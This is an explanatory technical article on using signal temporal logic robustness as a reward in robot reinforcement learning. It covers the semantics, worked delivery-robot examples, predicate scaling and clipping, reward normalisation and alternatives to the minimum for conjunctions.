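# Signal temporal logic robustness as a reward for robot learning and continuous control

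## What signal temporal logic says and how robustness is computed

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot or the voltage in a circuit. Each statement has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a recorded trajectory meets the requirement. The program can also compute a number called the robustness degree, or robustness, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement, negative if it breaks it, and larger in size the further the trajectory is from the borderline. Since about 2015, researchers have used robustness as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This lets an engineer write down what a robot has to do, including deadlines and distances, and calculate the reward from that instead of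 inventing and tuning one by hand.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The model assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For a mobile robot, the state might include its position and speed, and the action might be a command to the wheels.

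A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over a run, or episode. Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It usually does not know the probabilities that govern the environment, so it has to estimate from experience which actions lead to high returns.

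STL does not fit this model perfectly because an STL requirement applies to a whole trajectory. The right action may depend on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current position.

### Predicates and operators

An STL formula is built from predicates, which are conditions of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and f is a real-valued function that the designer chooses. The value of f at a given moment is the predicate's margin. A positive margin means the condition holds with room to spare, and a negative margin means it fails.

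Take a delivery robot that carries a parcel to a goal while a person stands nearby. Within steps 0 to 4 it must at some point come within 1 m of the goal, and throughout those steps it must stay at least 0.5 m from the person. This takes two predicates:

- goal: 1 − (distance to the goal) ≥ 0
- clearance: (distance to the person) − 0.5 ≥ 0

At 4 m from the goal the goal margin is −3, and at 0.8 m it is 0.2.

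The operators "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates in the usual way. Each temporal operator has a time interval [a, b], measured from the current moment. "Always[a,b] φ" means that φ holds at every moment in the interval, and "eventually[a,b] φ" means that it holds at some moment in the interval. "φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂" means that φ₂ holds at some moment in the interval and that φ₁ holds up to that moment. The symbols for these operators are □, ◇ and U, with G ("globally") and F ("finally") as alternatives for the first two. The original logic treats time as continuous, but a learned controller acts in discrete steps, and work on robots generally measures the intervals in steps.

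Some operators can be defined from others. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) uses a grammar with only predicates, "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually φ" is then short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". Operators can also be nested. For example, with time in minutes, "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] A" means that at every moment in the first seven minutes, the robot will visit region A within the next three minutes.

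The delivery robot needs no nesting. Its formula is

eventually[0,4] goal **and** always[0,4] clearance

and the two requirements on either side of the "and" are its conjuncts.

### From margins to a score

Donzé and Maler reach the quantitative rules by a small change to the ordinary true-or-false ones. Write true as +1 and false as −1. Then "and" is the minimum of its inputs, "or" is the maximum, and "not" is a minus sign. "Always" is a long "and" over time and "eventually" a long "or", so they become a minimum and a maximum over the interval. Robustness keeps all of these rules and changes only the bottom layer, where each predicate now contributes its margin in place of +1 or −1. The result is the standard semantics, with ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at step t:

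| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(xₜ) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | min( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) ) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | max( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) ) |
| always[a,b] φ | min of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | max of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | max over t′ from t+a to t+b of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), min of ρ(φ₁, t″) over t″ from t up to t′ ) |

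The robustness of a whole trajectory is the value at t = 0.

Suppose that the delivery robot produces this trajectory:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goal margin | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Distance to person (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Clearance margin | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The calculation works outwards from the predicates.

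1. "Eventually goal" takes the best goal margin: max(−3, −2, −1, 0.2, 0.4) = 0.4.
2. "Always clearance" takes the worst clearance margin: min(1.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0) = 0.3.
3. "And" takes the smaller of the two: min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3.

The robot meets its requirement with a robustness of 0.3, set at step 2, when it passes 0.8 m from the person. If it had finished exactly on the goal, with a goal margin of 1, the robustness would still be 0.3. This effect is called shadowing. Both margins are in metres, so the minimum compares two distances. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result has no direct physical meaning when a formula mixes units.

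Nested formulas use the same procedure but require more intermediate values. To score "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] A", a program first computes the robustness of "eventually[0,3] A" at each step from 0 to 7, then takes the minimum. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) call this sequence of values a robustness trace in *STLCG++*. Their software, written for the deep-learning libraries PyTorch and JAX, builds one trace for each part of the formula and passes it to the enclosing operator.

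Only the "until" rule takes some practice. If "clearance until[0,4] goal" replaces the robot's formula, the rule treats each step in turn as the moment of arrival. Steps 0 to 2 give negative values because the robot is still too far from the goal. Step 3 gives min(0.2, 0.3) = 0.2 and step 4 gives min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3, so the maximum is 0.3 again. But the requirement is different, because the robot may now approach the person after arriving, perhaps to hand over the parcel. If the clearance margin at step 4 were −0.2, the original formula would score −0.2, while the "until" formula would stay positive because the robot had already arrived at step 3.

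The robustness value depends on whether the rule checks clearance at the moment of arrival. Donzé and Maler's quantitative rule checks it only before that moment, which gives 0.3. The rule in Kapoor and colleagues also checks it at that moment, which gives 0.2. Two software packages may give slightly different values because they follow different conventions.

### What the number guarantees

A score is sound if its sign always agrees with whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, treat soundness as the basic requirement for any such score, and note that most of the alternatives other researchers had recently proposed give it up to make optimisation easier. Some scores have one-sided soundness, which means that a positive value guarantees satisfaction, but a trajectory with a negative value may or may not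 satisfy the formula.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, prove that under the standard semantics a positive robustness value implies satisfaction and a negative value implies violation. A value of zero is inconclusive because, when f(x) = 0, "f(x) ≥ 0" is true and its negation is false, yet both have a robustness of 0.

If a trajectory has robustness r, and every margin in another trajectory differs from the original by less than |r| at every moment, then either both trajectories satisfy the formula or both violate it. This is because minimum, maximum and change of sign never amplify a disturbance. If each input changes by less than |r|, the output also changes by less than |r|, so it cannot cross zero.

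If the delivery robot's actual position differs from its recorded position by some distance, its distance to any fixed point differs by at most that much. So if a position sensor error or a push puts the robot less than 0.3 m from its recorded position at every step, it still reaches the goal in time and keeps clear of the person. If the person's position is also uncertain, the two errors must add up to less than 0.3 m at every step.

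The guarantee covers changes in the signal's values but not in its timing. If the robot sets off two steps late, its goal margins over steps 0 to 4 become −3, −3, −3, −2, −1, and the robustness falls to −1. The original robustness of 0.3 doesn't measure this sensitivity to delay. Donzé and Maler defined a separate measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

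The scores above are also limited by sampling, because they use five snapshots and the robot moves between them. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a verdict on the samples carries over to the continuous motion. The main condition is that the signal must not stray between two samples by more than the computed robustness. The delivery robot's distance to the goal falls by at least 1 m in each of the first three intervals, well over the computed robustness of 0.3 m, so the score does not rule out that the robot passed closer to the person between two steps.

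### Why the number is a lower bound

Fainekos and Pappas treat each possible signal as a point in a space, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. The true robustness of a signal that satisfies the formula is its distance to the nearest signal that violates it, and for a violating signal it is minus the distance to the nearest satisfying one. In general nobody can compute the set of satisfying signals directly, so the rules with minimum and maximum serve as a substitute. Fainekos and Pappas prove that this substitute never overstates the true distance, provided that each predicate's margin is itself a distance. They call the computed number the "robustness estimate" and keep "robustness degree" for the true distance. Later papers on STL, including those on learning, use "robustness degree" for the computed number.

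In their example of a gap between the two, a signal stays at 0 forever, and the formula requires it to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1 at every moment. Together the ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal can drift by 2 before it breaks the formula. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearest end of each range, so the rules give max(1, 1) = 1, half the true distance. The gap arises because a signal must leave both ranges at once to violate the "or", and the distance to a point outside both can exceed the distance out of either one.

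In the worst case, the estimate carries no information. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of the formula "always (the signal is at least 0 or at most 0)", which no signal can violate. For a signal that stays at 0, the true distance to violation is infinite, but the computed value is 0.

The gap matters more for a reward than for a test, because a learning agent maximises the computed score and has no access to the true distance. In the example with two ranges, the computed score is 1 at 0 and 1.5 at 0.5. An agent would therefore leave 0, where the true distance to violation is 2, and settle at 0.5 or −0.5, where it is 1.5. Logically equivalent formulas can give different rewards, so the designer can avoid this problem by writing the two ranges as the single predicate 2 − |x| ≥ 0, which scores 2 at the centre.

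The estimate is exact for some formulas. Fainekos and Pappas show that it equals the true distance for a satisfying signal when the formula contains only "and" and "always" (with any "not" applied directly to a predicate), and for a violating signal when it contains only "or" and "eventually". The delivery robot's formula mixes the two kinds of operator, so neither result applies, but the estimate is still exact on this trajectory because moving the robot's position at step 2 by 0.3 m towards the person brings it to the edge of violation.

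### The horizon of a formula

The horizon is the length of signal needed to decide whether a formula is satisfied, and it is computed recursively from the formula. A predicate has horizon 0. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged, and "and" and "or" take the longer of their two parts' horizons. "Always[a,b]" and "eventually[a,b]" add b to the horizon of the formula they enclose. The delivery robot's formula has horizon 4, so in discrete time it needs the five samples from step 0 to step 4.

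The time horizons of nested operators add up. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a 10-minute mission that must visit regions A and B every 3 minutes. The formula is "always[0,7] (eventually[0,3] A and eventually[0,3] B)", and its horizon is 7 + 3 = 10 minutes. Of the paper's two sample signals, one visits both regions often enough and has a robustness of 0.35. The other misses region B in the first 3 minutes and has a robustness of −1. The formula's robustness is undefined on a signal shorter than 10 minutes, which makes it awkward to use with an algorithm that needs a reward after every action.

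### Where the idea came from

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science as a way to specify how programs should behave over time. Early versions dealt with discrete states and the order of events. Engineers who test analogue circuits need real-valued quantities and real deadlines, so in 2004 Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL). They also gave a procedure that builds a checking program from a formula and runs it on a simulator's output. In one of their examples, the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger fires, that value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

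STL originally had only a pass-or-fail verdict. Fainekos and Pappas replaced this kind of verdict with a number for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and Donzé and Maler extended the idea to STL a year later. They objected that pass or fail does not distinguish a signal that barely violates a requirement such as x ≤ c from one that violates it by a wide margin. The difference matters because simulations contain numerical error, models are approximations, and a near miss may need only a slight parameter change while a large violation may need a new design. A passing signal can also be close to failing. Fainekos and Pappas show two signals that both satisfy the rule "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units", but a little noise is enough to make one of them fail. Donzé and Maler wanted the number to guide a search through simulations towards the parameter values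 that matter.

Reinforcement learning also uses a number to guide a search, so robustness was easy to adapt to it. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) trained a simulated robot to move between regions of a map, and proposed expected robustness as an objective alongside the more familiar probability of satisfying the formula. In one of the paper's illustrations, two paths visit the same pair of regions and both satisfy the formula. The path through the centres has a robustness of 0.3, and the path that clips the corner of one region has a robustness of 0.05.

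Jones and colleagues also argue that if no policy can satisfy the formula, an algorithm that maximises the probability of satisfaction may return any policy, because that probability is zero for all of them. An algorithm that maximises expected robustness still returns the policy that comes closest on average. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues approximated both objectives in a form that suits Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step.

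The argument about failure also applies to formulas that a good policy can satisfy, because an untrained agent fails nearly all the time. Suppose the delivery robot keeps clear of the person early in training but never gets closer than 1.1 m to the goal. A pass-or-fail reward would give it the same score as a robot that never left its starting point. Robustness would give it −0.1 and the stationary robot −3, so the learning algorithm has a difference to learn from before the first success.

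## Scaling and bounding the predicates

The standard semantics fixes how margins combine, but the designer still has to choose the function inside each predicate. The choice of units changes the robustness but not whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. For example, the predicates x ≥ 5 and 100x ≥ 500 hold for exactly the same signals, but at x = 5.2 the margin is x − 5 = 0.2 for the first and 100x − 500 = 20 for the second.

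The change of units only multiplies the reward by 100 when there is a single predicate, but it can change what the agent learns when there are several. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot writes clearance in centimetres and leaves the goal in metres. On the trajectory from the previous section, the worst clearance margin becomes 30 instead of 0.3, the best goal margin stays at 0.4, and the robustness rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The robot could now pass the person at 0.51 m without losing any reward, because a clearance margin of 1 cm already counts as 1, the most that the goal predicate can give. If the robot comes 5 cm too close, though, it scores −5, the same as if it had never come within 6 m of the goal. So a predicate whose units inflate its margin has little effect on the robustness while it holds, but dominates it when it fails.

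A designer can rescale a predicate without changing its meaning by replacing f with h(f), where h is any strictly increasing function with h(0) = 0. Each margin keeps its sign, so the robustness does too. If every predicate gets the same h, and h(−z) = −h(z), the new robustness is h of the old one, and trajectories keep their ranking. The ranking can change when different predicates get different functions.

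### Dividing by the range of the signal

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose position ranges from 0 to 10 and battery level from 0 to 100. The formula requires the position to exceed 5 and the battery level to exceed 30. At position 6 and battery level 80, the margins are 1 and 50, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, 1. At position 6, the robustness is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100, so it does not distinguish a battery level of 31 from a full battery.

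They normalise every signal to the interval from −1 to 1 and halve the resulting margin, which amounts to dividing the original margin by the width of the signal's range. The position margin becomes 1/10 = 0.1, and the battery margin becomes (level − 30)/100. Another option is to divide by the largest margin that the predicate can reach, which is 5 for position and 70 for the battery. At position 6, the three versions give these scores:

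| Battery level | 31 | 35 | 40 | 44 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by signal range | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divided by largest margin | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After either division, a low battery pulls the score down. The minimum still causes shadowing, so the battery stops affecting the score once it reaches 40 if we divide by the signal range, or 44 if we divide by the largest margin. One unit of position is worth 10 battery points under the first scaling and 14 under the second. The logic doesn't determine which is right, so the designer has to decide.

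A scaled score still has a physical meaning if the designer records the scales. If the margin of predicate i is divided by sᵢ and the final score is r, the verdict stays the same as long as each margin changes by less than |r| × sᵢ. A score of 0.1 in the middle row of the table means that the position can be off by almost 1 and the battery reading by almost 10 points at the same time without changing the verdict.

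Early work on robustness as a reward had the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) trained a robot on a task that combined a target slot, gripper timing and obstacle avoidance.

The robustness reward focuses the agent on whichever sub-task is furthest behind, which helps when the sub-tasks' robustness values have similar scales. If one sub-task's robustness changes on a different scale, the agent may work on that sub-task alone and fail at the rest. The researchers normalised the predicates by hand and left an automatic method to future work. Choosing these scales reintroduces some of the manual tuning that a logical reward was supposed to remove.

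Chalupa and colleagues recommend normalising signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. This works well for a battery, which has a fixed maximum, but less well for the distance between two vehicles, because a bound wide enough for every case squeezes ordinary values into a narrow band near zero.

### Scaling by the predicate that decides the score

Falsification is the search for inputs that make a system break a requirement, and it has the same problem with mixed units. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, use the formula

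always[0,10] (speed < 50) **or** eventually[0,30] (engine revolutions > 2700)

where speed lies between 0 and 120 and engine revolutions lie between 0 and 4800. The speed margin can then range from −70 to 50, and the revolutions margin from −2700 to 2100. In their test case, speed peaks at 5 and revolutions peak at 1000. The margins are 45 and −1700, and "or" takes the larger, 45.

Dividing the score of 45 by 2100, the largest margin in the whole formula, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near failure even though the car is far below the speed limit. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by the largest margin of the predicate that decided the score, and they call that predicate's range of margins the effective range of the formula. Here the score came from the speed predicate, whose largest margin is 50, so the result is 45/50 = 0.9. For nested formulas, a program follows each minimum and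 maximum down to the predicate that supplied the value and uses that predicate's range.

Two features make this method unsuitable as a reward without changes. It sets every negative score to 0, which is harmless in a search for failures but gives a failing agent the same score however badly it fails. It also picks the smallest raw margin before scaling, so the score can jump when a different predicate has the smallest margin. In the position and battery example, at a battery level of 30.9 the battery margin is the smallest, at 0.9, and the scaled score is 0.9/70 ≈ 0.013. At 31.1 the position margin is the smallest, and the score jumps to 1/5 = 0.2.

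The designer can avoid both problems by scaling each predicate's margin before combining them, dividing positive margins by the largest possible margin and negative margins by the absolute value of the lowest. The speed margin is still 0.9, the revolutions margin becomes −1700/2700 ≈ −0.63, and the result of "or" is again 0.9. If speed had peaked at 85, its margin would be −35/70 = −0.5, and the formula's score would be −0.5 instead of 0. The designer still needs to know the ranges in advance.

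### Squashing and clipping

Saturation means capping a margin so that further distance from the boundary adds little or nothing. One way is to apply the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that is close to the identity near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) replaces each margin f with tanh(f) and leaves the rules for the operators unchanged. The paper's signals mostly stay between −3 and 3, so the predicates x − 10 ≥ 0 and x − 10⁷ ≥ 0 both fail on a typical signal, but their raw robustness differs by a factor of about a million. With tanh, both robustness values are almost exactly −1.

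Bortolussi and colleagues trained a model to predict a formula's robustness from the robustness of other formulas. On signals with three components, squashing cut the median relative error from 0.045 to 0.006. This is evidence that squashed scores are easier to predict, but the experiment involved no agent or control task.

Tanh also depends on units, since tanh(0.3) is 0.29 and tanh(30) is 1 to many decimal places. A reward therefore needs a scale s, as in tanh(f/s). Hard clipping is simpler and replaces any margin outside a chosen interval by the nearest end of that interval. With margins in metres, the options compare as follows:

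| Margin | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(f) | −0.9999 | −0.995 | −0.762 | 0.291 | 0.905 | 0.9998 |
| tanh(f/3) | −0.931 | −0.762 | −0.322 | 0.100 | 0.462 | 0.905 |
| Clipped to [−1, 1] | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand side of the table shows that saturation weakens an agent's incentive to build up margin it does not need. A robot that moves from 2 m to 5 m away from the person raises its raw clearance margin from 1.5 to 4.5, although only 0.5 m is required. When clearance determines the score, this move raises the score by 3 without saturation, by 0.09 with tanh(f) and not at all with clipping.

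On the left-hand side, saturation reduces or removes the reward for progress. An untrained robot that advances from 6 m to 4 m from the goal raises its raw goal margin from −5 to −3. This earns 2 without saturation, 0.005 with tanh(f) and nothing with clipping. Random variation between episodes could easily hide a difference of 0.005. With tanh(f/3), the same progress earns 0.17, but the needless detour earns 0.44.

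*PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on many tasks written in a related temporal logic, describes the same trade-off. A larger scale gives guidance from further away, and a smaller one gives sharper guidance near the boundary. The method sets the initial scale to a chosen quantile of the absolute margins that the agent meets early in training, so it doesn't need known ranges. The margins shift as the agent improves, so the first estimate can become outdated, but updating it changes the reward for the same behaviour.

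For many requirements, the designer can avoid the trade-off by capping only the positive side. If both of the delivery robot's margins are capped at 0.3 m, the trajectory from the previous section still scores 0.3. A trajectory that ends closer to the goal and stays farther from the person also scores 0.3, so the detour adds no reward. A robot that gets no closer than 3 m to the goal still scores −2, compared with −3 for one that gets no closer than 4 m. A score of 0.3 now guarantees tolerance only to disturbances below 0.3 m, so the cap should be at least as large as the disturbances the robot has to withstand. Very tight limits on both sides make the score close to a pass/fail result, which is useful when the objective is satisfaction probability.

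### When distance is the wrong margin

Rescaling can't fix a predicate that measures the wrong quantity. Suppose two cars are both 1 m inside the edge of their lane, one driving parallel to the edge and the other drifting towards it at 1 m per second. A margin based on distance is the same for both, although the drifting car will leave its lane in one second.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2023), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, replace the distance with a measure of how likely the predicate is to keep its present truth value. They compute it in four steps:

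1. Check whether the predicate holds now.
2. Sample 1,000 trajectories that the car could follow over the next 1.5 seconds, discarding any that it could not physically drive. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths.
3. At each time step, find the fraction of sampled trajectories on which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these fractions is P.
4. Rescale P to lie between 0 and 1, and add a minus sign if the predicate fails now.

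The rescaling is (P − Pmin)/(Pmax − Pmin), where the limits come from a dataset and depend on whether the predicate is true or false. When the predicate "in the same lane as another vehicle" is true, the limits are about 0.19 and 0.99, so a P of 0.8 gives a margin of about 0.76. The drifting car has a lower P than the car driving parallel to the edge, because more of its possible trajectories soon leave the lane.

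Sampling is too slow to repeat while driving, so Lin and colleagues trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from similar past cases, to estimate the result from quantities such as relative distance and speed. They used highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, and predicates from formalised German interstate rules. An estimate takes less than 5 milliseconds on average. The estimates almost always had the correct sign on test data, but the model receives the predicate's current truth value as an input, so a correct sign is little evidence that the size of the margin is accurate.

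They also measured how much large normalising constants shrink a score's range. Over 1,000 random data points, the older distance-based margin for "in the same lane" spanned only 0.47 out of a possible 2, while the predictive margin spanned 1.96. The older margin's constant had to be large enough to allow for rare cases in which vehicles are far apart sideways.

In a further test, Lin and colleagues added robustness to the cost function of a trajectory planner. The formula required keeping a safe distance, not braking unnecessarily and obeying the speed limit. Over 100 random traffic scenarios, 88.23% of the trajectories planned with predictive margins had higher robustness than the human driver's, compared with 53.95% of those planned with distance-based margins. Each version was scored by its own robustness measure, so the gap does not show how much better one planner drove than the other.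 The planner also chose the lowest-cost trajectory from many candidates, so the study does not show whether an agent would learn well from the predictive margin.

The method has its own drawbacks. The margin depends on the prediction model, and a score of 0.76 can no longer be read as the number of metres of error the car can tolerate. Rescaling can also magnify noise. When the predicate "brakes abruptly" is true, P ranges only from 0.387 to 0.415 in the data. With 1,000 samples, random error in P could be as large as 0.015, about half of that range, before the Gaussian process smooths it.

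### How the size of the reward affects training

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a neural network that estimates the return from each state. It usually learns by reducing its squared error, so large rewards have a disproportionate influence. If the delivery robot wanders 100 m from the goal, its goal margin is −99. An error of 99 in the critic's estimate contributes 9,801 to the squared error, while an error of 0.3 near the goal contributes 0.09. The critic then adjusts mostly to the rare excursion and learns less from the states where the robot has to make fine distinctions.

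Rewards given at every step add up to even larger returns. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant reward of −3 gives a return of −300. In general, if rewards have magnitude at most R, returns have magnitude at most R/(1 − γ), so bounding the margins also bounds the returns the critic has to predict.

Designers can also normalise the reward during training, but some common methods work poorly with robustness. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) deals with a power grid in which line failures cause penalties far larger than the usual costs. Its method subtracts each episode's mean reward and divides by the episode's standard deviation, but uses the raw rewards for evaluation. With this normalisation, the same learning rate worked on two grids of different sizes.

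Standardising rewards within each episode would erase most of the information in a robustness score given only once, at the end. If the delivery robot receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 0.3, the standardised final reward is 2. It is also 2 if the last reward is 0.05, and −2 if the last reward is negative, so the result depends only on the sign of the robustness, not its size. Using the same scale for all episodes avoids this.

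*Return-based Scaling* (2021) identifies problems with other simple methods. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation ignores any constant offset. Rewards that alternate between 0 and 1 have the same standard deviation as rewards that alternate between 100 and 101, but their returns are about 50 and 10,050 with a discount factor of 0.99. Dividing returns by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can shrink them too much, because typical errors are often much smaller than the largest possible one.

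Outliers can also distort the scale. If nine scores are close to 0 and one is −1,000, the standard deviation is about 300, so dividing by it shrinks a difference of 1 between two ordinary scores to about 0.003. *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (2022) tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach into a hole and received a large penalty for hitting the ground. Only a normalisation that resists outliers captured both the penalty and the distance to the target, and guided the robot down the hole.

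An experiment outside robotics shows how much a single normalising constant can matter. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce reusable solvers, and changed only the estimate of the largest value that one reward term could reach. The mean pass rate over three training runs fell from 97.83% to 70.40%. Two runs dropped to between 55% and 58%, while the third reached 98.50%, so trying only the third would have hidden the problem.

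### Choosing scales and caps

A designer can set up the predicates in five steps:

1. **Check the quantity.** Find two states with the same margin and ask whether they are equally close to failure. If speed or direction makes a difference, include it in the function or use a predictive margin.
2. **Set the exchange rates.** Decide how much change in one margin matters as much as a given change in another, and divide each margin by the corresponding amount. Operating ranges give a reasonable first guess. The delivery robot can keep both margins in metres if a metre matters equally for each.
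3. **Cap the positive side** at the largest disturbance the robot has to withstand, such as 0.3 m.
4. **Leave room on the negative side.** Record the margins of an untrained agent and put any lower limit well below them. A delivery robot that starts 6 m from the goal has a margin of −5, so a limit of −10 preserves its early progress and still removes an outlier of −99.
5. **Test the choice.** Fix the scales before training, use several random seeds, and repeat the runs with individual scales halved and doubled. Compare the resulting policies by how often they satisfy the original formula, since rewards on different scales are not comparable.

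## Combining several requirements into one score

Once the margins have sensible scales, the score must combine them. The standard semantics uses the minimum for "and", which always has the right sign but gives little information about progress when several requirements need improvement at once.

### Shadowing

Robustness is the minimum of the conjuncts' margins, so progress on any conjunct but the worst leaves it unchanged. This effect, called shadowing, can slow training. Suppose that early on the delivery robot gets no closer than 4 m to the goal and passes the person at 0.3 m. Its goal margin is −3 and its clearance margin is −0.2, so its robustness is −3. If it then learns to pass at 0.8 m, the clearance margin rises to 0.3 but the robustness stays at −3. Both episodes get the same score, so the reward gives the learning algorithm no signal to keep the improvement.

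Ties make shadowing worse. If two conjuncts are tied for the minimum, the minimum rises only when both improve. Many algorithms explore by making random changes to the policy. If ten conjuncts are tied and a random change is equally likely to raise or lower each one independently, only about one change in a thousand raises all ten.

*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect, which it calls masking, in a gradient-based optimiser. When the optimiser maximised a close approximation of the minimum over five conjuncts, only the worst conjunct rose noticeably at each iteration, until another became the worst, so all five took many iterations to turn positive. With "or" in place of "and", only the best alternative rose, and the optimiser never switched to another. That is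 a problem if the alternative that scores best at the start never turns positive.

Shadowing is also useful. Because the minimum depends only on the worst-satisfied requirement, a robot can't make up for hitting someone by parking very precisely. Any replacement for the minimum should give credit for partial progress without letting success on one requirement cancel failure on another.

### Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness

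Mehdipour and colleagues replaced the minimum with averages. Their arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness scores a conjunction of M requirements with robustness values ρ₁ to ρ_M as follows:

- If every ρᵢ is positive, the score is ((1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂)…(1 + ρ_M))^(1/M) − 1.
- Otherwise, the score is (1/M) × the sum of min(ρᵢ, 0).

A satisfied conjunction gets a geometric mean, shifted by 1. Small values lower this mean more than they would lower an ordinary average. A violated conjunction gets an ordinary average in which every satisfied conjunct counts as zero.

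The sets {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} both have a minimum of 1, but AGM scores the first 1 and the second 6.82. For the second set, adding 1 to each value gives a product of 2 × 11⁴ = 29,282, whose fifth root is about 7.82, and subtracting 1 gives the score. Mehdipour and colleagues use normalised margins, so the numbers in their example are smaller. Values of 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.2, while 0.2 and 1 score 0.55.

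Anyone who implements AGM should take the violating case from the original paper, because Varnai and Dimarogonas reprint it with max(ρᵢ, 0) instead of the negative part, min(ρᵢ, 0). For the values −1 and 1, the reprinted formula gives +0.5 even though one requirement fails, while the original gives −0.5. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (Ahmad, Vasile and colleagues, 2023) also uses the negative part when it adapts AGM to a related logic. The difference looks like a sign error in the typesetting, since Varnai and Dimarogonas list AGM as sound and the reprinted formula is not.

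If AGM replaces only the minimum in the delivery robot's "and", leaving the usual rules for "always" and "eventually", the failing episodes above score −1.6 (margins of −3 and −0.2) and −1.5 (margins of −3 and 0.3). Learning to keep clear of the person now raises the score by 0.1. Passing even further away adds nothing while the robot still misses the goal, because a satisfied conjunct counts as zero. The successful trajectory from the first section, with margins of 0.4 and 0.3, scores 0.349, or 0.612 if the robot finishes exactly on the goal.

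One drawback of AGM as a reward is that its score jumps at the boundary between success and failure, so two nearly identical trajectories can get very different rewards. With a goal margin of 0.4, for example, raising the clearance margin from −0.001 to 0.001 raises the score from −0.0005 to 0.184.

The score also no longer measures how much disturbance the system can tolerate. An example from Mehdipour and colleagues combines values of 0.2 and 1 into a score of 0.55, but the conjunction fails as soon as the weaker value drops by 0.2. This contradicts their description of a positive score as a margin within which perturbations do not change whether the requirements are met.

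AGM also changes "or" by averaging the positive parts of all the alternatives when the "or" is satisfied, so values of 1 and 0.2 score 0.6, and only 1 and 1 score 1. A robot that may recharge at either of two stations then earns more for also visiting the other one, which is the wrong reward if the designer is indifferent between the stations.

Mehdipour and colleagues found that AGM helped under noise. They computed control sequences for visiting two regions within set time windows, added random noise to the controls, and ran 100 simulations at various noise levels. The plan that maximised AGM failed in 41% of cases on average, compared with 58% for a plan that maximised a smooth approximation of standard robustness. But the AGM plan stayed in each region for two or three steps and the other plan for only one, so the gain probably comes from AGM's averaging over time rather than across requirements.

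### Six properties of a good "and"

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked how to design an "and" operator that would help an agent learn. They needed to design only this operator. "Not" flips the sign of the score, so "or" follows by negating the inputs, applying "and", and negating the result. The temporal operators then follow from "and" and "or", as in the standard semantics.

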